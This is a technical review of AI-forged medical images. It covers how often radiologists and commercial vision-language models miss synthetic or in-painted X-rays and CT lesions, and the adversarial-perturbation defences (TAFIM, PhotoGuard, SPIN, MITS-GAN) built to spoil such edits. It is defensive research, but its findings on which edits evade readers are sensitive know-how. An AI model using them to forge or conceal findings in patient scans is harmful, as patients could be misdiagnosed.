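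Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested two of the newer generators, GPT-Image-2 and a Gemini image model. Four radiologists, who knew that some of the images were fake but not how many, caught 45.0% of the fakes and mistook 7.6% of the real X-rays for fakes. They labelled only about 38% of all the images as fake, when 80% were.

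Half of these fakes came from a written description alone. For the other half, Wang and colleagues also gave the generator a normal X-ray of someone of the same sex and similar age, and asked it to add the disease. The radiologists caught 56.1% of the first kind and 34.0% of the second. The second figure is more relevant to tampering, because someone using a general-purpose editor to inject a disease into a patient's X-ray would do much the same thing. For fakes of the second kind made with GPT-Image-2, the detection rate was 30.2%.

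The largest group of readers, 182 radiologists, took part in an online survey by Robert Cronshaw and Michelle Williams of the University of Edinburgh. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* reports that they recognised 75.0% of the synthetic images and 83.4% of the real ones. They did best on X-rays, at 91%, and worst on CT, at 70%, and only 24% recognised one head CT as synthetic. However, the survey included only 20 synthetic images. EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills* reports that these came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, an old general-purpose model, after further training on 20 to 30 pictures of each type, nearly all showing normal anatomy. The survey therefore provides little evidence about lesions or about what a current generator could do.

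### What the percentages count

These percentages measure different things, so they can't be averaged into a single rate at which fakes deceive radiologists. The 99% in the CT-GAN trial is the share of patient readings that were wrong. In the *Radiology* study, the 41% is a share of readers and the 75% is a share of all images, including real ones. The 45% that Wang and colleagues report is a share of fakes.

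According to RSNA, synthetic X-rays tend to look too perfect, with overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and lungs that are too symmetrical. Those clues are of little use against a local edit, since the bones, spine and most of the lungs belong to a real patient. Tests on wholly synthetic images therefore probably overstate how often a radiologist would catch a small in-painted tumour. *LesionStudio* (2026), which describes a research platform that inserts lesions into emission tomography scans (images of where a radioactive tracer collects in the body), offers some support, though it tested only one physician, who found 26 of 30 inserted lesions but could not tell them from the patients' own (AUC 0.49).

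Making a wrong diagnosis is different from failing to spot a fake. The radiologists in the *Radiology* study made the right diagnosis on about 92% of images, real or synthetic, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. A synthetic X-ray has no patient behind it, so the "right" diagnosis is the disease the image was generated to show. The altered scans in the CT-GAN trial came from real patients, so a radiologist who accurately described what an altered scan showed would misdiagnose the patient.

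A radiologist can also get the diagnosis wrong and still notice the tampering. In an earlier mammogram study reported by Health Imaging, Becker and colleagues used CycleGANs to alter images and asked three radiologists to rate the signs of cancer and the likelihood of manipulation. At the higher of two resolutions, the radiologists' AUC for detecting cancer fell from 0.80 on the originals to 0.37 on the altered images, which is worse than guessing and shows that the edits pushed their ratings towards the wrong answer. Yet all three could identify the altered images, mostly because of visible artefacts. The attack would look successful if only diagnoses were counted, but in practice it would probably have prompted an inquiry.

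In *RoentMod* (2025), two readers judged 745 of 800 edited chest X-rays realistic. They knew that a model had edited every image, so their realism ratings don't show that the edits would deceive anyone.

### Software that still reports an erased lesion

The newest diagnostic tools include vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) used in-painting to erase lesions from 219 images, including colonoscopy frames, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT. They then asked nine commercial models a yes-or-no question about each image, such as whether it showed a polyp. The models still reported the erased finding on 41.1% to 61.6% of the images. The nine included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the problem is not limited to outdated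 software.

The nine models may have reported erased lesions because the in-painting left traces of them. Specialists who did not know which images had been edited accepted only 20 of the 36 erasures, so off-the-shelf in-painting often does a poor job. But even on those 20, the models reported the erased finding in 43.3% of readings. They seem to have answered partly from the question and the surrounding anatomy. None reported a finding on a blank grey image, so they were using the picture to some extent.

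An attacker trying to hide a lesion from one of these models would therefore often fail, even though the model had not detected the edit. This is little comfort to hospitals, because the same models reported findings on 9.0% to 30.9% of unedited images that had no lesion. Gurram and colleagues also trained a small model on edited images so that its answers would depend on what each image showed, and it reported the erased finding on only 9.6% of images. The training made the model better at reading images, but this also makes a convincing removal more likely to deceive it, so training a model to resist tampering is a separate problem.

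### Whether warning or training readers helps

Warning radiologists about tampering is clearly better than not warning them. Blum (2026) reports in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* that 76% of the radiologists in the *Radiology* study had not known that tools like ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays, and people don't look for forgeries they think are impossible. However, the warning in the CT-GAN trial barely helped radiologists detect CT scans with cancer removed.

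Radiologists who suspect tampering can mistake genuine scans for fakes. Zhou and colleagues gave five specialists 100 real mammograms before showing them any altered ones, without saying whether the set contained fakes. Three of the five called 40% to 45% of the images fake. *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (2025) describes one cause of such errors. The two least experienced radiologists in that study rejected real X-rays showing pacemakers, catheters or surgical clips because they did not recognise the devices.

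The training in the mammogram study did not improve the five readers' average accuracy, which was 64% both before and after. Only Reader 3 clearly improved. Reader 2 caught 14 percentage points more of the altered images but accepted 16 points fewer of the real ones, which looks more like a greater readiness to say "fake" than an ability to see the difference. Reader 1 got no better at catching altered images and became worse at recognising real ones, Reader 4 hardly changed, and Reader 5 declined. The results in the study's table don't support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that the training helped every reader but the least experienced, with little or no loss in recognising real images.

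Other training has worked better. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* reports a randomised experiment with 32 American intelligence analysts, in which 30 minutes of instruction raised accuracy by 9 percentage points. Most of the gain came from recognising real images, the task at which the mammogram readers got worse. Those readers were given only pictures to compare, with no explanation, so better instruction might have helped them too. But the analysts were not looking at medical images. In *Using a Visual Turing Test to Evaluate the Realism*, cardiologists who had done little better than guessing on synthetic heart scans improved by about 20% on a second attempt. Part of any gain from training may therefore come from getting used to one generator's output, and that part might not carry over to the next generator.

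Years of experience made no measurable difference in either the *Radiology* study or the Edinburgh survey. Radiologists with a relevant specialty were slightly more accurate in the Edinburgh survey, classifying 80.7% of the images correctly, compared with 76.9% for the others.

Even a modest rate of false alarms would be hard for a hospital to tolerate, because nearly all of its scans are genuine. Suppose that 10 scans in 10,000 are altered and that radiologists perform as they did in Wang and colleagues' study, catching 45.0% of fakes and wrongly rejecting 7.6% of real images. They would catch four or five of the altered scans and reject about 760 genuine ones. In practice, radiologists would soon raise fewer alarms, and would then catch fewer forgeries too.

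Comparing a scan with another image may help radiologists more than a general warning. Wang and colleagues took fakes that a radiologist had missed and showed each one to the same radiologist beside a real X-ray of the same disease, and detection improved. However, the radiologists knew that one image in each pair was fake. The nearest equivalent in a hospital is the patient's own earlier scan, but a real new tumour would differ from that scan just as a forged one would.

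## How can a defender train against a manipulation model?

A defender who has a copy of a manipulation model can calculate a protective perturbation that spoils the model's edits. If this works, catching a forgery no longer depends on a radiologist becoming suspicious. Researchers developed nearly all of the methods for doing this on ordinary photographs, many of them of faces, to stop people making deepfakes.

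### Three objectives that are easy to confuse

The word "adversarial" covers this calculation and two older ones, which adjust different things and produce different results.

A GAN trains a generator $G$ against a discriminator $D$. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, summarised its objective as

$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D, G)$$

where $V$ is larger the better $D$ separates real images from generated ones. Both networks change, taking turns, and nothing limits how far the generator's images may move. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that if both networks could represent any function, the contest would end with generated images distributed exactly like real ones and $D$ giving every image a probability of ½. Actual networks come with no such guarantee, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. When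 training goes well, the result is a generator of convincing images, which is what the attacker wants.

Adversarial training makes a model resist misleading inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed it as

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

For each image $x$ with correct label $y$, the inner step searches for the change $\delta$ that causes the greatest error. The outer step adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to reduce that error, and the search then repeats against the new weights. Only the perturbation $\delta$ is limited. It must belong to a set $S$ of allowed changes, such as those that alter no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. This training produces a model, such as a diagnostic program, that pixel noise misleads less often.

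Protection aims for failure instead. Ruiz, Bargal and Sclaroff (2020), in *Disrupting Deepfakes*, looked for the perturbation that solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; L\big(G(x+\delta),\, G(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $G$ is the manipulation model, and $L$ is the distance between its edit of the protected image and its edit of the original. The double bars with the infinity symbol stand for the largest change to any one pixel, which $\varepsilon$ limits to keep the protected image close to the original. Only $\delta$ changes, while the manipulation model stays fixed.

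This is the inner step of adversarial training without the outer one. The defender searches for the input that harms the manipulation model most and stops there, because the defender does not want the model to recover.

The search itself usually takes the form that Mądry and colleagues recommended, projected gradient descent. It repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L)\right)$$

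Each step moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount $\alpha$, in whichever direction increases $L$. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any pixel that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back within that limit. Mądry and colleagues ran this search on five test images from 100,000 random starting points each, and the final error for a given image was much the same every time. They attacked classifiers of small pictures, however, and the search proved less dependable against image generators.

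### Why the manipulation model stays frozen

Gradients pass back through the frozen manipulation model, as they do through a GAN's discriminator while the generator trains, and show how much each input pixel contributed to the change in the edit:

$$\nabla_{\delta} L = J_G(x+\delta)^{\top} \, \nabla_{G} L$$

The matrix $J_G$ contains how strongly each output pixel responds to each input pixel, and the model's weights determine those responses. The defender applies the correction to the perturbation, or to the weights of a protection model that produces it.

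If training could also change the manipulation model, the easiest way to make its edits worse would be to damage its weights. The defender would then have a broken copy of the model and a useless perturbation, while the attacker's copy would work as before.

The drawback is that the simulated attacker never adapts, and a real one can. Ruiz and colleagues retrained StarGAN, a face editor that changes attributes such as hair colour and age, to resist perturbations. Perturbations computed in ten steps disrupted all of the original model's outputs and 87.6% of the retrained model's. With weaker perturbations, computed in a single step, the share disrupted fell from 100% to 17.2%.

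Even those figures overstate the protection, because Ruiz and colleagues computed the perturbations against the retrained model. A real defender would have to choose the perturbation before the attacker retrains the model. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such protections, points out that the defender controls an image only until its release, after which the attacker controls everything. The survey also found that researchers had tested most protections mainly against attackers who adapt weakly or not at all. A scan may stay in a hospital's PACS for years, so an attacker could edit it with a model that did not exist when the defender computed the perturbation.

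### A worked example with two features

Even without any retraining, a perturbation computed for one editor may do little to another. Suppose an editor takes two features of an image and multiplies the first by 5 and the second by 0.5. The defender has a budget of 0.1 for the total change, measured as a straight-line distance, and wants to move the editor's output as far as possible:

$$\max_{\delta} \sqrt{(5\delta_1)^2 + (0.5\delta_2)^2} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \delta_2^2} \le 0.1$$

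The best choice is to spend the whole budget on the first feature. The output then shifts by $5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$.

If the attacker's editor swaps the factors, multiplying the first feature by 0.5 and the second by 5, the same perturbation shifts its output by only $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$, a tenth as much. The defender calculated the perturbation correctly but used the gradients of a different editor.

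A defender who has copies of both editors can divide the budget equally, changing each feature by about 0.07. That shifts either editor's output by about 0.36, which is less than the best attack on one editor achieves but much more than 0.05.

The type of budget also matters. If the defender could change each feature by up to 0.1 separately, the best perturbation would change both by the full 0.1 and work equally well on both editors. Many protection methods do limit each pixel separately, but a perturbation can still work much better on one editor than another, because real networks combine their inputs. For example, if an editor multiplies the sum of the two features by 5 and their difference by 0.5, raising both features by 0.1 shifts its output by 1. If the factors are swapped, the same perturbation shifts the output by only 0.1.

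### Disrupting deepfakes one image at a time

Two groups worked on this at about the same time. Like Ruiz and colleagues, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Disrupting Image-Translation-Based DeepFake Algorithms with Adversarial Attacks*, ran a separate search for every photograph. They defined failure in two ways. Their distorting attack uses the objective above and pushes the edit away from what the forger wanted. Their nullifying attack pulls the edit back towards the original photograph:

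$$\min_{\delta} \; L\big(G(x+\delta),\, x\big)$$

Nullifying the manipulation of a scan would leave the forger with the patient's true anatomy, but no sign that anyone had tried to alter it. Distorting the output leaves evidence if the damaged image reaches a reader, but a forger who checks the image first will see the damage and discard it. Distortion is therefore most useful against software that alters scans automatically, with nobody checking the output.

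Yeh and colleagues tried using a GAN's own discriminator, which scores how realistic an image is, as the objective and got poor results. Their explanation is that a discriminator at the end of training responds only to the subtle differences between real images and good fakes, so its gradients barely affect the edit. Measuring the distance between images directly worked much better.

Ruiz and colleagues counted an edit as disrupted when that distance passed a threshold at which distortion would be obvious to people. With 20 steps per image, they disrupted every test output from StarGAN and from two versions of CycleGAN. The Jekyll disease generator is based on CycleGAN's design, but the versions they tested edited horses and landscapes. They disrupted only 30% to 35% of outputs from GANimation, which changes facial expressions, but doubling the perturbation limit raised this to between 84%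 and 94%.

They also dealt with a problem that the formula does not show: the defender rarely knows what edit the attacker will request. When they computed perturbations for one facial expression and GANimation then produced another, they disrupted 45.7% of outputs, compared with 68.7% when the expressions matched. Rotating through all the expressions during the search raised the disruption rate to 75.6%. Someone protecting lung scans faces a smaller version of this problem, because CT-GAN has only two generators, one for adding cancer and one for removing it.

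Pixel distance only roughly measures what a reader would notice. *DeepFake Disrupter* (2022) reports that faces with visible distortions could still get past automatic deepfake detectors. Scans could have the opposite problem, because an edit might differ enough from the one the attacker intended to score as a success for the defender, yet still show a believable tumour.

### TAFIM protects a face in one pass

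Searching for a new perturbation for every image is slow, taking about 17.5 seconds for a 256 by 256 pixel photograph on one graphics card, according to Aneja, Markhasin and Nießner (2021) in *TAFIM*. They instead trained a protection model $g$, a network with about 29 million weights that takes in a photograph and produces a perturbation for it. Once trained, it needs 10.66 milliseconds per photograph on the same card.

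The network also receives a global pattern $\delta_G$, a single perturbation that training adjusts to suit all the photographs at once. This gives the network a starting point, and Aneja and colleagues found that it worked better with the pattern than without. For photograph $X_i$, the protected version is $X_i^p = X_i + g(X_i, \delta_G)$, and the version with only the global pattern is $X_i^{G} = X_i + \delta_G$. Software clips both to valid pixel values. Training then minimises

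$$\sum_i \Big[ \lVert f(X_i^p) - Y \rVert_2 + \lVert f(X_i^{G}) - Y \rVert_2 + \lambda \left( \lVert X_i^p - X_i \rVert_2 + \lVert X_i^{G} - X_i \rVert_2 \right) \Big]$$

The frozen face editor is $f$, and $Y$ is a fixed target image in one solid colour. The first two terms are small when the editor produces $Y$ instead of an altered face. The terms after $\lambda$ are small when the protected photograph looks like the original, and $\lambda$ balances the two aims. As in the two-feature example, the perturbation's total size matters, but TAFIM penalises that size instead of capping it. Gradients pass through $f$ to adjust the protection model and the global pattern.

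A defender can choose a fixed image that the manipulation model should produce from any protected photograph. Training then minimises the distance between the model's output and that target, instead of maximising damage to the output. A fixed target also makes a failed manipulation obvious, and a different target for each tool shows which one was used. Aneja and colleagues assigned white to pSp, which reconstructs and blends faces, blue to the face-swapping program SimSwap, and red to StyleCLIP, which edits faces from written instructions. A forger using SimSwap on a protected photograph should get a blue rectangle.

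**Simulated compression.** Websites usually compress photographs as JPEG files, which can erase a faint perturbation. Training can prepare for this by compressing each protected photograph before the editor receives it, but JPEG rounds numbers, and gradients cannot pass usefully through rounding. A tiny change to the input normally leaves the rounded number exactly as it was. Aneja and colleagues replaced rounding with a smooth staircase:

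$$x \;\rightarrow\; x - \frac{\sin(2\pi x)}{2\pi}$$

This turns 2.3 into about 2.15. True rounding would give 2, but the approximation has a slope that training can follow. If $\Psi^q$ is the whole simulated compression at quality $q$, the first term of the loss becomes $\lVert f(\Psi^q(X_i^p)) - Y \rVert_2$. Training picks a new quality between 1 and 99 at every step. When Aneja and colleagues trained only at quality 80, the protection failed at quality 30. They used real JPEG compression for the tests, so the results don't depend on the approximation being exact.

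A defender seldom knows which program the attacker will use. Yeh and colleagues tried summing the objectives for four editors. Nullifying still worked, because every editor's output moved towards the same photograph, but the distortions were weaker. They suspected that the editors pulled the perturbation in different directions and their effects partly cancelled.

TAFIM starts with a separate protection model for each editor $k$, which produces a perturbation $\delta_i^k$. A second network then decides how much weight $\alpha_i^k$ each of these gets at every pixel, and a third network, $r$, refines the mixture:

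$$\delta_i^{\text{all}} = r\left(\sum_{k} \alpha_i^k \odot \delta_i^k\right)$$

The weights at each pixel add up to 1. Training adjusts the second and third networks to bring each editor's output close to its own colour while keeping the combined perturbation small. For the three editors, the combined perturbation worked about as well as three specialised protections, and clearly better than the protection from one network trained on all three from the start. It also worked on two programs not used in training, but both used pSp to process the face first, so they shared a component with an editor that TAFIM already covered.

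The trained network was faster than the per-image search, and its results varied much less. The search sometimes found a poor perturbation that left the edit largely intact.

The speed matters a great deal for CT, since a lung scan of 600 slices would take nearly three hours at 17.5 seconds a slice, compared with about six seconds at TAFIM's rate. Real slices are larger than these photographs, so both times would be longer. MITS-GAN, a protection designed for CT scans, also trains a network instead of running a search.

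Lesions are harder to protect than faces, though. The face-editing models that TAFIM defends against process the whole photograph, so they receive the whole perturbation. An in-painting model blanks the region it will fill, which deletes any perturbation there. With CT-GAN, the perturbation would have to act entirely through the tissue around the blanked centre to disrupt what the model generates inside it.

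### What diffusion editors require

The editing models in TAFIM make an image in a single run of the network, but a diffusion model runs its network dozens of times. *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) adapted the frozen-model technique to diffusion models, in a method now known as PhotoGuard. The paper used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a latent diffusion model. This kind of model uses an encoder $\mathcal{E}$ to compress the image into a shorter set of numbers, the latent, then does all the denoising on the latent and converts the result back into an image.

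PhotoGuard has two versions. The cheaper one deals only with the encoder and never runs the denoising at all:

$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert \mathcal{E}(x+\delta) - z_{\text{target}} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $z_{\text{target}}$ might be the latent of a plain grey image. A person still sees the original photograph, while the denoising steps start from something close to grey. But the written instruction keeps its full effect. When Salman and colleagues protected a photograph of two men and asked Stable Diffusion for a wedding, it produced two men in wedding suits, with visible flaws.

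The second version treats the whole editor $f$ as the frozen model and aims at its final image:

$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert f(x+\delta) - x_{\text{target}} \rVert_2^2$$

This time the edited image showed no wedding suits. But working backwards through dozens of denoising steps requires storing the intermediate results of every step, and these did not fit on a graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory. Salman and colleagues therefore had to pass gradients through only a few steps.

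The evaluation compared 60 edits of protected photographs with the same edits of unprotected ones, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The encoder version of the protection scored 0.58 and the full version 0.50. Random noise of the same strength scored 0.75, so part of the change came from disturbing the photograph at all. Each test used a random starting point that had given a realistic edit of the original, and reused it for the protected copy. This makes the comparison fair, but a real attacker could keep trying new starting points until one gave a usable result.

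A defender must work without knowing the instruction or the random noise, and calculating through the whole denoising process is too computationally demanding. According to *DCT-Shield* (2025), most later methods disturb only the encoder, the noise estimates or both. *SPIN* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the remaining denoising steps can smooth these disturbances away before the final image appears.

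SPIN instead estimates the final image from an early step. A noisy latent $z_t$ is a known mixture of a clean latent and noise, so once the network has estimated the noise $\hat{\epsilon}$, simple rearrangement gives an estimate of the finished edit:

$$\hat{z}_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\hat{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

As before, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ sets the mixture of image and noise. The defender runs the frozen editor for about one step, adds fresh random noise to create four slightly different continuations, and estimates the finished edit for each. The defender then adjusts the perturbation to move the four estimates, on average, as far as possible from the edit of the unprotected image. Gradients pass back through only a short stretch of the denoising.

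Gu and colleagues tested SPIN on 500 general images with two open editors, InstructPix2Pix and one based on Stable Diffusion 3. They changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, half the limit in PhotoGuard's original tests. A protection counted as successful when two AI models both classified the edit as not following the instruction or as badly degraded. In the table, "known" means the instruction used to compute the perturbation, and "new" means five other instructions.

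| Method | Stable Diffusion 3, known / new | InstructPix2Pix, known / new | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard, encoder version | 58% / 67% | 83% / 82% | 8.4 |
| PhotoGuard, full version | 66% / 64% | 83% / 81% | 311 |
| SPIN | 90% / 85% | 94% / 91% | 16 |

SPIN's lead is large on Stable Diffusion 3 and smaller on InstructPix2Pix. Small differences in the table probably mean little, since PhotoGuard's encoder version scored higher on new instructions than on the known one for no obvious reason. Most of SPIN's advantage seems to come from estimating the finished edit. On Stable Diffusion 3, random noise moved the final latent by 0.06, a perturbation computed from one continuation moved it by 0.28, and using four continuations raised that only to 0.31.

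None of those images were medical. A change of 8/255 is easy to overlook in an ordinary photograph, but on a CT scan displayed over a range of 1,500 Hounsfield units, it could change any voxel's value by up to 47 units. SPIN also runs a separate search for each image, so at 16 seconds a slice, a 600-slice scan would take more than two and a half hours. PhotoGuard's full version would take over two days.

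In *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) avoid computing a separate perturbation for each image by adding the same one to every image. This shared pattern makes a diffusion editor treat each picture as if it showed a chosen subject, such as the footballer Ronaldo. They report results that match or beat several per-image methods, whereas Aneja and colleagues had found a shared pattern weaker than a tailored one for face editors. A hospital would have to consider that an attacker who learned the pattern from one scan could try to remove it from all the others.

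All of these methods require the defender to have a copy of the manipulation model or a similar model to use in its place. *MIRAGE* (2026) aims to protect images from commercial editors whose weights are private. Salman and colleagues had earlier proposed that developers offer a service that protects images against their current models, and train each new model to fail on the old perturbations as well. That might work for the large commercial editors, but it would not stop an attacker who trains a private lesion generator, as Mirsky and colleagues did with CT-GAN on a single graphics card.

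## How does MITS-GAN protect CT scans, and how good is the evidence?

Pasqualino, Guarnera and colleagues (2024) describe MITS-GAN, a protection model built for CT. It redraws each slice of a scan with small changes that should make CT-GAN's edits visibly damaged. They trained it against a frozen copy of CT-GAN and compared it with TAFIM, the one-pass protection for face photographs. They report that MITS-GAN changed the scans less than TAFIM did before any tampering, and damaged the edits more. This advantage is probably real, but its size is hard to trust. Some of the published measurements contradict each other, and the study included no radiologists.

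### From an original slice to a protected one

MITS-GAN starts with Gaussian noise $\delta$, random numbers drawn from a bell curve independently of the scan. A small network called the Noise Net uses five convolutional layers to turn this noise into a pattern $N(\delta)$. Convolutional layers slide small filters across an image and calculate each output from nearby pixels. MITS-GAN then adds the pattern to the slice $x$ as an extra channel, like the separate red, green and blue channels of a colour photograph. More convolutional layers combine the two channels and output the protected slice $x^p$.

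The noise therefore enters the generator as a separate channel rather than being added to the pixels. Pasqualino and colleagues argue that the generator would learn to remove noise added to the slice as if it were an image fault, whereas it can use a separate channel as extra information. *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation* (2026) describes a family of defences that, like this one, train a network to output the protected image. TAFIM's network instead outputs only a perturbation, which the software adds to the photograph.

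During training, the protected slice goes to two other networks. A discriminator with eight convolutional layers estimates the probability that a slice is an original. The frozen CT-GAN takes a 32-by-32-pixel patch and adds or removes a tumour, and the software pastes the patch back to give the edited slice $\hat{x}^p$. A squared-error term measures how much the edited slice differs from the protected one. Training should reward the generator for slices that the discriminator rates as likely originals and that CT-GAN edits badly.

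### The objective as printed and as described

The paper prints the training objective as

$$\min_G \max_{D,M} \; L_d(D,G) + \alpha L_m(G,M)$$

$$L_d = \mathbb{E}_{x^p}[\log D(x^p)] + \mathbb{E}_{x,\delta}[\log(1 - D(G(x,\delta)))]$$

$$L_m = \mathbb{E}_{x,\delta}\left[(M(G(x,\delta)) - G(x,\delta))^2\right]$$

Here $G$ is the generator, $D$ the discriminator, $M$ the frozen CT-GAN, and $\alpha$ the weight on damage. As written, these formulas would train a different system from the one described in the text.

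The generator minimises the whole sum, including the damage term $L_m$, so it would learn to produce slices that CT-GAN's edits barely change. This aim is reasonable and resembles the nullifying attack that Yeh and colleagues tried on face editors. But the text states that training maximises the squared error, so that tampering leaves noticeable artefacts.

CT-GAN's weights are frozen during training, even though it also appears under the max. If they were trained, CT-GAN would learn to make edits as different from the scan as possible and would soon stop producing believable tumours.

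The discriminator's loss has a separate error. Its first term should contain original slices, but the printed version has protected slices in both terms, so the discriminator would be trained to label the same images both real and fake. Its optimal output would always be ½, making $L_d$ equal to $-\log 4$ whatever the generator produced. Nothing would then keep the protected slices looking like CT. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the algorithm in the same paper computes the loss from both $x$ and $x^p$.

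A version that matches the text is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x,\delta}[\log(1 - D(G(x,\delta)))] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\delta}\left[(M(G(x,\delta)) - G(x,\delta))^2\right]$$

The results support the minus sign on the damage term. Damage to the edited patches grew with $\alpha$, and at the highest setting those patches were much further from the originals than the protected patches. A generator that minimised the damage term would have kept the edited and protected patches close together.

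The released code raises a question of its own. MITS-GAN runs in PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. According to the README that Pasqualino and colleagues published with the code, CT-GAN's two generators come as files for Keras, a different library, and users have to ask CT-GAN's developers for them. Gradients do not normally pass from one library to the other, and the README mentions no conversion. They matter because the correction that the damage term sends to the protected slice is

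$$\nabla_{x^p} L_m = 2\,(J_M - I)^{\top}\,(M(x^p) - x^p)$$

Here $J_M$ is CT-GAN's matrix of pixel responses, and the identity matrix $I$ appears because the protected slice is also used directly in the comparison. If the gradients stopped at CT-GAN, $J_M$ would drop out, and the generator would learn nothing about CT-GAN's weaknesses. It could only move its own pixels away from CT-GAN's output. It is worth checking whether the training script passes gradients through CT-GAN, and which sign it gives the damage term, before reusing the code.

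### What the damage term rewards

Measuring damage against the protected slice can reward changes to healthy tissue that give no protection, even when the gradients are complete. Nothing the protection model changes in the blanked centre of CT-GAN's input can affect the edit, but changes there can still raise the model's score. Suppose CT-GAN draws a nodule at 0 Hounsfield units where the protected slice shows lung at −850, a difference of 850. If the protection model darkens the lung to −900, the difference grows to 900, although the forged nodule is the same.

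It also rewards successful forgeries to some extent, since a perfectly convincing tumour differs a great deal from the lung it replaces. Ruiz and colleagues avoided both problems in their work on faces by comparing the edit of the protected image with the edit of the original. For CT-GAN, that would mean maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\delta}\left[(M(G(x,\delta)) - M(x))^2\right]$$

which is zero whenever the protection makes no difference to the forgery.

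The objective also contains no term that compares a protected slice with its own original. The discriminator receives one slice at a time and assesses whether it could be real, so a slice might pass easily even if the generator had smoothed away a small nodule. The generator receives the original as input, and its design makes copying easy, but the objective does not require an accurate copy. TAFIM, by contrast, directly penalises distance from the original. The squared-error term in MITS-GAN only rewards damage, so it cannot preserve fidelity, although Pasqualino and colleagues credit it with doing so as well as resisting edits.

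### Flat noise against a 3D editor

Any protection has to work through the pixels that remain after CT-GAN blanks the centre of its input cube. The cube spans 32 slices. In the middle 16, blanking removes 256 of the patch's 1,024 pixels and leaves a frame of 768. The other 16 slices keep the whole patch.

MITS-GAN processes each slice without seeing its neighbours, while CT-GAN's filters combine several slices at once, which makes protection harder. Unrelated noise patterns in neighbouring slices would partly cancel, since an average over $n$ of them keeps only $1/\sqrt{n}$ of their strength, or about 58% for three slices. A pattern that repeated from slice to slice would keep its full strength. Pasqualino and colleagues describe their noise as independent of the image, which may mean that every slice gets the same noise, but they don't say whether they draw it once or draw new noise each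 time.

The MITS-GAN paper also doesn't explain how CT-GAN, which needs a cube as input, can edit a 32 by 32 patch from a single slice. This could matter because if training fed CT-GAN a stack of 32 identical slices, for example, the protection would be trained on an input that no real scan produces.

MITS-GAN works slice by slice, which takes less computing power than a 3D network. Pasqualino and colleagues also see an advantage in that the design still protects a scan when an attacker alters only some of the slices. But CT-GAN always edits a block of neighbouring slices, so a protection that coordinated its changes across the block would suit this attack better.

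### What the tests measured

Pasqualino and colleagues used the same public collection of 888 lung scans that Mirsky and colleagues took CT-GAN's training examples from. Each scan has between 95 and 764 slices of 512 by 512 pixels. They trained MITS-GAN on 80% of the scans, about 710, and tested it on the other 178 or so. CT-GAN had probably been trained on nodules from some of the test scans.

They used four measures of how close two images are. Root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between corresponding pixels, so a few large errors count heavily. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares that error with the full range of intensities, $\text{MAX}$:

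$$\text{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{MAX}}{\text{RMSE}}\right)$$

The unit is the decibel (dB). Higher values mean closer images, and the error doubles with every drop of about 6 dB.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images $a$ and $b$ by their average brightness $\mu$, their contrast $\sigma$, and the extent to which they vary together, $\sigma_{ab}$:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1}{\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1} \times \frac{2\sigma_{ab} + C_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2}$$

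The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. The last measure, LPIPS, runs both images through a network trained to recognise pictures and compares the network's internal responses. Lower values mean closer images. LPIPS agrees well with people's judgements of ordinary photographs, but this doesn't show that it agrees with radiologists' judgements of CT scans.

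Every comparison below is with the original, unprotected scan. The first value in each cell is for MITS-GAN and the second is for TAFIM.

| Image compared with the original | RMSE | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole slice, protected | 169.5 / 194.9 | 27.9 / 21.7 | 0.170 / 0.383 | 0.983 / 0.945 |
| Whole slice, protected and then edited | 198.3 / 233.8 | 21.2 / 21.5 | 0.226 / 0.391 | 0.970 / 0.981 |
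| Patch, protected | 50.6 / 66.1 | 26.7 / 18.9 | 0.372 / 0.342 | 0.992 / 0.972 |
| Patch, protected and then edited | 84.3 / 79.5 | 11.3 / 18.5 | 0.591 / 0.346 | 0.740 / 0.866 |

In the last row, which matters most, lower PSNR and SSIM are better for the defender because they mean that CT-GAN's patch is further from the original tissue. MITS-GAN damages the patch more than TAFIM does on all four measures. Its PSNR of 11.3 dB corresponds to a typical error of 27% of the intensity range, compared with 12% for TAFIM's 18.5 dB.

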